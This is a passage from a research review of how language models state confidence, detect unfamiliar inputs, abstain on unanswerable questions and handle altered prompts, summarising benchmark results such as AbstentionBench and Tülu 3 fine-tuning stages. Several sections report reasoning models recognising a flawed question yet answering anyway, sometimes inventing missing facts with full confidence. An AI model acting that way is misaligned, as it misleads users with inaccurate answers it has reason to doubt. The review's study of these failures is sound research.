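| Four programming sets, Fan and colleagues | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 87.3% → 76.3% | 0.690 → 0.753 |

ECE improved in all three cases. On mathematics, the improvement came almost entirely from higher accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' run, ECE fell by more than half while average confidence stayed at about 91%. The gain also depended on what the model was trained on. When Fan and colleagues gave the mathematics tests to the model trained on programming, its average confidence was still about 90%, but it solved only 56.4% of the problems and its ECE was 0.335.

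On programming, confidence instead fell by about 11 points, but this result is much less certain. Fan and colleagues repeated the training three times, and the ECE on programming had a margin of ±0.070, compared with ±0.005 for a method that also rewards accurate confidence. Plain RLVR doesn't score confidence, so confidence can drift in different directions from one run to the next.

Chance could also explain why the two studies disagree about discrimination. Stated confidence became nearly useless for separating right answers from wrong ones in Ma and colleagues' run, with an AUROC of 0.532, but became more useful in Fan and colleagues' run. The studies also used different test sets and amounts of training, which could explain the disagreement too.

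The GRPO model still had some information about which answers were correct that its stated confidence didn't convey. Fan and colleagues replaced the single number it wrote with an average of the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training, so the averaged confidence ranked the answers better. However, it was still too high, and the ECE hardly changed.

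### When the last token reveals nothing

Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models answered common-sense questions or judged whether prompts were safe, and their confidence was the probability of the final token, such as "B" or "unsafe". On the common-sense questions, GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% and lowered its ECE from 0.168 to 0.148. Its average confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, rose from 97.3% to 98.6%. SFT raised accuracy only to 81.3% but cut ECE to 0.060.

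This pattern held at every size and on both tasks, and the SFT models were also better calibrated on related datasets left out of training. One would expect this, since SFT's training objective is a proper scoring rule and GRPO's isn't. However, the training objective wasn't the only difference, because the SFT models answered at once while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first.

The reasoning matters because it usually settles the answer. If a model has just written that the first three options can't be right, the next token is almost certain to be "D", whether or not the reasoning was sound. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models, looking for any with well-calibrated final tokens, and concluded that there were none for reinforcement learning to favour. After a chain of reasoning, the probability of the final token mostly measures whether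 the answer follows from the reasoning, so a probability near 1 is a poor guide to how uncertain the model was when it began.

All these experiments started from versions of Qwen3 that its developers had already fine-tuned and that were overconfident before RLVR. The experiments show that RLVR didn't correct this overconfidence, but not how it would affect a well-calibrated base model.

### The evidence that reasoning models do better

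*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It compares six reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models. All had about 32 billion parameters. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC alike.

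Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 72.7% of the time and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 71.8%, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. The chat model put over 80% of its answers at the 85% or 95% confidence level, while the reasoning model used a wider range of levels. On a harder set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

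Yoon and colleagues attribute these models' calibration to the way they reason. When they edited R1-Distill's chains of thought to remove the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retracted, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing its discussion of its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063. So considering other answers seems to help most, because it gives the model some evidence of how strong its own answer is.

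This is a benefit of reasoning rather than of RLVR itself. Yoon and colleagues got similar improvements from the ordinary chat models, without further training, by showing them three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. R1-Distill itself learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. RLVR may therefore help indirectly, by producing models that reason this way, even though its reward doesn't favour calibration.

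### Harder questions

In the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result for one of the same pairs of models. They argue that some of the reported gains from RLVR reflect unequal testing conditions and models attempting more questions. As a control, they gave models hard factual questions and measured accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence on only the questions that every model in a group had attempted.

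| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.4% | 0.591 | 76.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5% | 0.640 | 81.5% |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 17.1% | 0.600 | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 66.3% |

The last column again adds accuracy and ECE to estimate average confidence. R1-Distill was better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct in Yoon and colleagues' tests but worse here, probably mostly because of the difficulty of the questions. Yoon and colleagues noticed that R1-Distill rarely states a confidence below 55%. A model that does this can be well calibrated on questions it gets right 73% of the time, but not on questions it gets right 17% of the time. R1-Distill's estimated average confidence was about 77% on TriviaQA and 82% on Tu and colleagues' much harder questions, so it didn't become less confident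 when the questions were harder. The prompts also differed, which may have contributed.

The control doesn't show that reinforcement learning was to blame. The model trained with reinforcement learning had a slightly lower ECE than R1-Distill, which was trained by imitation, and the same was true of the 14-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for R1-Distill and 63 for the reinforcement-learning model, so most of the increase in willingness to answer had already appeared in the model trained by imitation.

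DeepSeek-R1 is the most encouraging case. Its accuracy was 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and its average confidence was about 11 points lower. Calibration really did improve, since the drop in ECE came mostly from lower confidence rather than from extra correct answers. This suggests that reinforcement learning and good calibration are compatible in a large model. But the two models differ in more than a single reward, and R1's ECE of 0.317 means it was still overconfident by about 32 points.

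### What is known about frontier models

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four leading reasoning models of early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They asked each model to state its confidence with every answer on five sets of questions. All four were typically overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% even when wrong.

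This is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' results, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still be too confident to trust. Yoon and colleagues compared the two kinds of model, while Mei and colleagues examined how well calibrated reasoning models are, without ordinary models for comparison.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on whether more reasoning improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved steadily as a reasoning model worked through its normal chain of thought. Mei and colleagues found that models became more overconfident when set to reason for longer, especially on questions they got wrong. But when Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue past the point where they would have stopped, calibration didn't reliably improve either. Perhaps the earlier reasoning brings up alternatives, while the later reasoning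 mostly adds support for an answer the model has already chosen. In Mei and colleagues' tests, asking models to look for flaws in the finished reasoning improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and newer ones answer many more questions correctly. Higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence is no more informative. After GRPO, the largest model in Yaldiz and colleagues' study got 94.4% of elementary science questions right, with an ECE of only 0.049. The SFT version had almost the same ECE, 0.043, at 91.8% accuracy. Yet the GRPO model's average confidence was about 99%, so its confidence gave little indication of which answers were wrong. Mei and colleagues likewise say that the models they tested seemed well calibrated on some easier sets because high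 accuracy masked their overconfidence.

Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty about current models by publishing calibration results, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Olmo 3. All nine reports give results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review, which dates from around May 2026, as an illustration rather than a complete survey and say they may have missed isolated cases.

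Without calibration scores, a rise in a developer's benchmark results can't be taken as progress on calibration, because nearly all those results measure only whether answers are right. The missing scores don't show that these models are badly calibrated, though. Outsiders can measure some of what developers don't report, but Mei and colleagues note that companies generally don't give access to the token probabilities of their best reasoning models. Outsiders therefore have to rely on repeated sampling and stated confidence, and GPT-5.2's stated confidence still depended partly on whether an answer appeared to be its own.

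Developers would only need to record a model's confidence in each answer to measure its calibration, because most of the benchmarks they already use mark answers right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a column for calibration scores. Kalai and colleagues would instead change the main score by penalising wrong answers, because a separate test of honesty has little influence while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

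## Do larger or fine-tuned models notice inputs they cannot handle?

Calibration tests normally use questions that have a right answer. But users also ask about things nobody knows, leave out a detail that the answer depends on, or send a specialised model a request from another field. A separate detector can catch such inputs by computing a score from the model's internal activations or probabilities and warning an operator when the score looks abnormal. The model can also point out the problem in its own answer. Some detectors are more accurate on larger models, but whether a model points out a problem seems to depend more on how its developers fine-tuned it than on its size.

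### How a detector recognises unfamiliar text

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection starts from a collection of familiar text, such as the requests a banking assistant should handle. The detector scores each new input by how unfamiliar it looks. The usual metric is again the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one.

The most obvious score is the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the whole input. A low likelihood is taken as a sign of unfamiliar text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail badly. Its familiar texts were posts from online newsgroups, and its unfamiliar texts were sentences from film reviews. With Llama 2 7B, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, which means it almost always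 rated the film review sentences as more familiar than the newsgroup posts.

Zhang and colleagues blame the length of the texts, since longer texts get lower likelihoods, just as longer answers get lower probabilities. The newsgroup posts were much longer than the review sentences, so the reviews looked far more familiar. Image models have a related fault that length can't explain. Some give higher likelihoods to pictures from a quite different set than to pictures from the set they were trained on.

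Zhang and colleagues instead divide the base model's likelihood by that of a copy fine-tuned on the familiar text:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the base model gives each token a probability of 0.30, and fine-tuning raises this to 0.36 on newsgroup posts but lowers it to 0.27 on film reviews. The base model's probability for a whole text, divided by the fine-tuned model's, is then below 1 for a post of any length and above 1 for any review. This ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on the test that the plain likelihood failed. In theory, the best possible score is the input's probability among unfamiliar texts divided by its probability among familiar ones. Nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar texts will be, so the base model stands in for human language in general.

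The ratio works less well when that assumption fails. On text-message spam, its AUROC was 0.866 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.810 with a 13-billion-parameter one, while the plain likelihood scored about 0.96 with both. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so the base model also assigns their messages a low probability.

Short questions are also difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, on general yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.13. Computing the ratio for the model's answer instead raised the AUROC to 0.61. When asked whether there were nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that had one and answered 30. The answer contained no warning for the user, although a detector can flag such answers.

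### Detection across model sizes

A detector can also measure how far a new input's embedding, the vector into which the model converts the text, lies from the embeddings of familiar examples. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with LLaMA base models of four sizes. When the unfamiliar texts came from a different field, such as trivia questions among film reviews, the distance score had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size, which left almost no room for larger models to improve.

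Model size mattered when the familiar and unfamiliar texts were more alike. Liu and colleagues took banking or travel requests made to a virtual assistant, treated half of the request types as familiar and tried to detect the rest. A detector might have to accept requests to transfer money, for example, but flag questions about an account balance. The table shows the results for cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar requests that the detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

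| Model | Banking, AUROC | Banking, missed | Travel, AUROC | Travel, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.891 | 59% | 0.887 | 74% |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.903 | 51% | 0.922 | 73% |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.910 | 42% | 0.928 | 52% |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.956 | 20% | 0.976 | 8% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on the familiar requests | 0.964 | 15% | 0.978 | 5% |

Fine-tuning the smallest model on the task helped slightly more than making the model nine times larger. The fine-tuning was ordinary next-token training on the correct labels, so the result is not evidence about RLHF or DPO.

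The models' output probabilities were much worse than their embeddings at separating familiar from unfamiliar texts. When the familiar texts were film reviews, the largest model's embeddings separated the two almost perfectly, but a score based on the probability of the most likely label had an AUROC of only 0.776 at 65 billion parameters, compared with 0.905 at 7 billion. Liu and colleagues explain that models without fine-tuning often fail to produce the label names at all. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.947 with this score.

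These results are for older models, and "unfamiliar" has a narrow meaning in them. LLaMA's training text almost certainly contains many questions about bank balances, which count as unfamiliar only because the task left them out. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable list of inputs it should accept. Outsiders also cannot access a closed model's embeddings, and *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) notes that calculating scores from embeddings can take a lot of computation even for open models.

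*AP-OOD* (2026) explains that many existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs assume a classifier with a fixed set of labels, which a text generator lacks. It proposes a detector that combines information from individual tokens, and reports better detection in summarisation and translation. For the effect of model size, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still cites the LLaMA study.

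### AbstentionBench

One could also rely on the model itself to notice. In their 2024 survey *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xu and Ding observed that OOD researchers had not yet widely tried asking a language model directly. The broadest test of whether models speak up without being asked is from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They combined 20 datasets and identified six reasons for not giving a definite answer:

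| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown answer | An unsolved problem or a future event |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
| Out-of-date information | A fact that changed after the model's training data ended |
| Subjective question | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted answer |
| Missing context | A dog's dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram, without the dog's weight |
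| Unclear intent | A question whose answer depends on the country, with no country named |

Kirichenko and colleagues say *AbstentionBench* has over 35,000 unanswerable questions. That count probably includes the answerable ones they added to catch models that abstain too often, because Inspect Evals' separate implementation has 39,558 answerable and unanswerable questions combined.

A model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, asking for the missing detail, correcting the premise or adding a caveat. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each answer does any of these. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

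No model did well on every set of questions. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details.

Size made almost no difference to how often Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models abstained when they should have. Recall was 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. More accurate models were better at abstaining on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions whose answers had recently changed.

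### What each stage of fine-tuning does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned them from the Llama 3.1 base models and released a version after each stage of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on answerable questions and average recall on unanswerable ones, with Meta's own fine-tuned models for comparison.

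| Model | 8B, accuracy | 8B, recall | 70B, accuracy | 70B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70% | 66% | 74% | 64% |

DPO raised recall by 10 points at both model sizes, so preference fine-tuning helps here. This may be because raters can often spot a false premise just by reading the question, which they can't do with a wrong date. DPO could therefore teach a model to correct false premises and still make it overconfident about facts.

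For most reasons to abstain, recall tended to rise during SFT and DPO, but when context was missing, it fell sharply during SFT. The finished 8-billion-parameter model was worse at noticing missing context than the base model. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few examples of this kind. If nearly every training question comes with enough information, a model that imitates the answers learns to answer even when context is missing.

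Some of the gains may also come from training on examples similar to the test questions. Tülu's fine-tuning data include the training portion of CoCoNot, and AbstentionBench includes CoCoNot's test questions. The improvement is real, but it may not extend to kinds of faulty question that are absent from the training data.

RLVR lowered recall by 2 points at 8 billion parameters and by 1 point at 70 billion. One would expect this from a reward that never favours admitting ignorance, but the drops are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

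The table also qualifies the finding that size doesn't matter. The larger Tülu model's recall was 14 points higher than the smaller one's after DPO, but only 5 points higher between the base models. With Meta's fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 66%, and the larger model did no better. So similar training may teach a larger model to abstain more readily, but the right training can apparently bring a model with about a ninth of the parameters to the same recall.

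### How far to trust the scores

The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of answers. With an error rate of 12%, differences of 2 or 3 points between models are hard to interpret. The sample came only from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it didn't test the judge on reasoning models. The judge's instructions also include the correct label for each question, which could bias the judge towards that label despite a warning that it may be wrong.

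A model can get high recall by hedging on everything. Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, was close to 1 on most datasets. But when Inspect Evals ran Llama 3.1 8B on 2,104 of the questions, it found almost the same recall, 65.7%, with a precision of only 54.2%. The precision figures may differ partly because Inspect Evals appears to have pooled all the datasets.

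The lower figure would affect how good the recall looks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. If the Inspect Evals sample had the same mix, Llama abstained on about 66% of unanswerable questions and 45% of answerable ones, so it distinguished between them, but not very well.

AbstentionBench also doesn't test whether models notice gaps in their own knowledge, which is a large part of the problem. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that such tests label each question as answerable or not, and the label is the same for every model. A question about somebody's birthday counts as answerable even if a particular model never saw the date in training, so a model could score well on AbstentionBench and still invent birthdays. *EARS* (2026) adds that questions altered by researchers may not resemble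 the faulty requests people really make.

### What reasoning training changes

The largest effect in AbstentionBench came from training models to reason at length. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the fine-tuned models they were built from. Recall dropped from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B to 46% in its R1-Distill version, and from 71% in Qwen2.5 32B to 43% in s1.1, an average drop of 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points, so the training had worked as intended on those questions.

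The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, the fields in which reasoning models do best. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the models often made one up. Letting s1.1 and R1-Distill reason for longer raised their accuracy but left their abstention unchanged or worse. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

A reward for correct answers can't be the direct cause in R1-Distill, which learned by imitating another model's reasoning. It may have learned from those examples to always reach an answer. Strong reasoning doesn't always come with such poor abstention, however. OpenAI's o1 had 80% accuracy and 66% recall, close to the best ordinary models, although nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the model it started from.

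The two pairs are too few to establish a general effect, and newer models have replaced them. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested six pairs of reasoning and instruction-tuned models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1. It used questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one quantity removed, and the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The instruction-tuned models did better on the unanswerable ones, though four of the six pairs accounted for most of that result.

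Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the difference. The wider range of models supports this, but two versions of a model may differ in more than their reasoning training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested frontier models on questions about images and documents, rather than text alone, and also found limited abstention, along with a trade-off between abstaining and accuracy.

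### Recognising the flaw and answering anyway

A model that answers an impossible question may have failed to detect the flaw in the question, or it may have detected the flaw and answered anyway. Better detection would help in the first case. In the second, training has to change what the model does after it detects a flaw.

Several results point to the second explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express uncertainty in their chains of thought and then give a definite answer. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests, models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, and the rest was largely redundant. They reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.1 went along with most of the impossible requests whose faults it had recognised.

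In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the gap more closely in five reasoning models. They used competition-style mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for instance by deleting key information, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. Abstention rates ranged from 17% to 54%. In some failures, the model invented facts and gave a complete solution. In others, it kept returning to the same difficulty until it reached its limit of 10,000 tokens.

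The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at some point when interrupted. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and a high percentage of the explanations were right. This second test is less convincing because the request reveals that the problem has a flaw.

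Their other evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Each probe was trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose as the model reasoned, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end. The activations therefore contain information about whether a problem is answerable, but the model may not use it. The training and test problems also came from the same dataset, so the probes may partly rely on traces left by the editing.

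Liu and colleagues also used the probes to decide when to nudge a model towards abstaining, without changing its parameters. The table shows how this affected abstention on unanswerable problems and accuracy on answerable ones.

| Model | Abstention, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
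| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Nudging the models reduced accuracy by less than 3 points, and they usually gave the right reason for abstaining. If they had no information about which problems were flawed, nudging them would also have eliminated many correct answers. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share of unanswerable problems on which it abstained for the right reason rose from 14% to 53%. The probe contributed to these results, so they show that the information is present in the models, but not that the models can act on it unaided.

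Larger models abstained more often in this experiment. The 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen abstained on 37% of problems and the 7-billion-parameter version on 21%. But Qwen3-8B did better than the larger R1-Distill model, so training again seems to matter at least as much as size.

Kirichenko and colleagues also got both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often, without a significant loss of precision, by using a system prompt that described when not to answer. They doubt that this addresses what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. But an instruction can't give a model much ability it lacks, so this result, like the probe results, suggests that models can often spot flaws even when their training doesn't lead them to do so. This is stronger evidence about flaws visible in the question than about gaps in a model's own knowledge, which the question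 doesn't reveal.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the role of training with a version of GRPO that rewards correct abstentions as well as correct answers and penalises reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether information is missing. It raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, without reducing their ability to answer ordinary questions. However, about 60% of the training examples were unanswerable, and they came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions. The result shows that small models can learn to abstain when rewarded for it, but not how they would behave with new kinds of faults or with users whose questions are nearly always answerable.

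## How much does scale help on unfamiliar or altered inputs?

Larger models usually do better on altered questions, but they also do better on the originals, so it is hard to tell whether they are less brittle. Suppose model A scores 80% on standard questions and 60% on altered versions, while a larger model B scores 95% and 85%. Accuracy drops by 20 points for A and 10 for B. But the alterations double A's error rate, from 20% to 40%, and triple B's, from 5% to 15%. B is the better model, but whether it is also less brittle depends on whether we compare the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors.

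Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes standard accuracy into account. They plotted the accuracy of image classifiers on a standard test against their accuracy on a shifted one, such as a new collection of photographs of the same kinds of object. They then fitted a trend to ordinary models, meaning those without special training for robustness. If *β*(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with standard accuracy *x*, the effective robustness of a model *f* is

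$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. A model with *ρ* = 0 does exactly as well on shifted inputs as its standard accuracy predicts.

Taori and colleagues fitted the trend to the log-odds of a correct answer. Model A's odds are 4 to 1 on standard questions and 1.5 to 1 on altered ones, so the alterations divide its odds by about 2.7. If the odds of every ordinary model fell by the same factor, B's would drop from 19 to 1 to about 7.1 to 1, an accuracy of 88%. B scores only 85%, so its effective robustness is about −3 points. By this measure B is slightly more brittle than expected, even though its accuracy drops half as much as A's. In a real test, the slope of the trend is estimated from data, which could change the result.

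Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and found that better network designs mostly improved accuracy on shifted images only as much as their accuracy on the standard test predicted. Only training on larger and more diverse data raised accuracy beyond that prediction, a gain called effective robustness, on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On newly collected photographs, the best examples gained 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2, so more data wasn't enough by itself.

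High effective robustness also doesn't guarantee better accuracy on altered inputs. Classifiers trained to resist tiny changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring video frames, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary versions of the same network.

### The same language models at different sizes

Researchers need results from many models to fit a trend like this. Most tests of language models compare only a few, but some compare different sizes from the same family.

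*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle small changes to existing test questions: misspelled words, active sentences made passive, rewrites in casual English or Singlish, and added negations. GPT-4o wrote the changes and people checked them. The score is the percentage of questions for which a model gets only one of the two versions right, so lower is better. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems.

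| Change to the question | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Active to passive | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Substituted words | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is far steadier than the smallest one on everything except negation. The largest model scores slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model, but the difference is probably noise because each score comes from only about 100 questions.

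Higher accuracy may also explain part of the improvement. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and its errors are random and independent across the two versions of each question, it will get exactly one version right 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At 95% accuracy, that falls to 9.5%. A more accurate model can therefore score as more consistent even if the alterations affect it no differently.

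Unlike the other changes, negation alters the right answer, as when "Tom gives away three of his apples" becomes "Tom gives away none of his apples". A model should ignore a misspelling, but if it ignores a negation, it will answer the original problem instead. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the errors on negated problems as a sign of memorisation. This would explain why scale helps so unevenly, since a larger model may get better at recognising a familiar problem despite surface noise without getting better at detecting that the problem has changed.

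Reasoning seems to help with some altered tasks but not others. On negated mathematics problems, where lower scores are better, the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 7% and 9%, compared with 15% to 18% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the largest Llama. But all five models scored between 22% and 24% on negation when the task was to follow writing instructions. When they had to find names of people, places and other entities in a text, the two reasoning models were less steady on average than the other three.

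Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested language models on prompts whose text was unchanged but split into different tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but the same letters can form other sequences of valid tokens. For example, "time" might enter the model as "t" and "ime". They split prompts at random in 27 languages and measured how much accuracy fell, as a percentage of normal accuracy. The last column below converts these losses into percentage points.

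| Test and model | Normal accuracy | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 44.3% | 21.1% | 9.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 19.9% | 9.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 14B | 45.3% | 16.2% | 7.3 |
| Reading questions, Qwen3 4B | 47.6% | 14.6% | 7.0 |
| Reading questions, Qwen3 8B | 58.1% | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| Reading questions, Qwen3 14B | 65.3% | 10.8% | 7.1 |

On the reading questions, models of every size lose about seven points of accuracy. The larger models lose a smaller percentage only because they start from a higher accuracy. The mathematics results are better evidence that scale reduces brittleness, because accuracy on normal inputs hardly changes with size, yet the largest model loses two fewer points than the smallest. This is a small improvement for a model with more than three times as many parameters.

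Model family mattered more than size. Across six tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its accuracy and Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%. Ghosh and Jyothi did not isolate the cause, which could be the training data, the tokenizer or the fine-tuning.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, with each question split into tokens in up to 30 ways. Its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split questions and from 78.3% to 81.8% on normally split ones. The relative loss from random splitting stayed at about 8.6%, so the training didn't make the model less sensitive to how the text was split.

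### Errors on questions that people find easy

An average score doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*. One fault they describe is "difficulty discordance", a mismatch between what people find difficult and where models fail. A model may solve a hard problem and fail an easy one, so users can't safely check only the hard ones. Another fault is a lack of avoidance, where models attempt tasks beyond their ability instead of declining them. Schellaert says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that human supervision won't solve the problem, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise their errors.

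A model can become less reliable in this sense while becoming more accurate. Suppose that, out of 100 hard questions, an older model gets 20 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 50, while a newer one gets 50 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 5. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the newer model scores 5 and the older one −10. If a wrong answer loses three points, as under Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 75% threshold, the newer model scores −85 and the older one −70. So whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful errors are.

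The title also combines two causes, scale ("larger") and fine-tuning ("more instructable"). The AbstentionBench results suggest that fine-tuning matters at least as much as size for whether a model declines to answer.

In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which they couldn't include in the paper. They call the examples anecdotal. The examples show that the faults persisted in late 2024, but not how common they were or whether they were becoming rarer. The models' answers to the tyre-fitting question in July 2026 showed that the mismatch between what models and people find difficult hadn't disappeared.

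### Do models only recite familiar problems?

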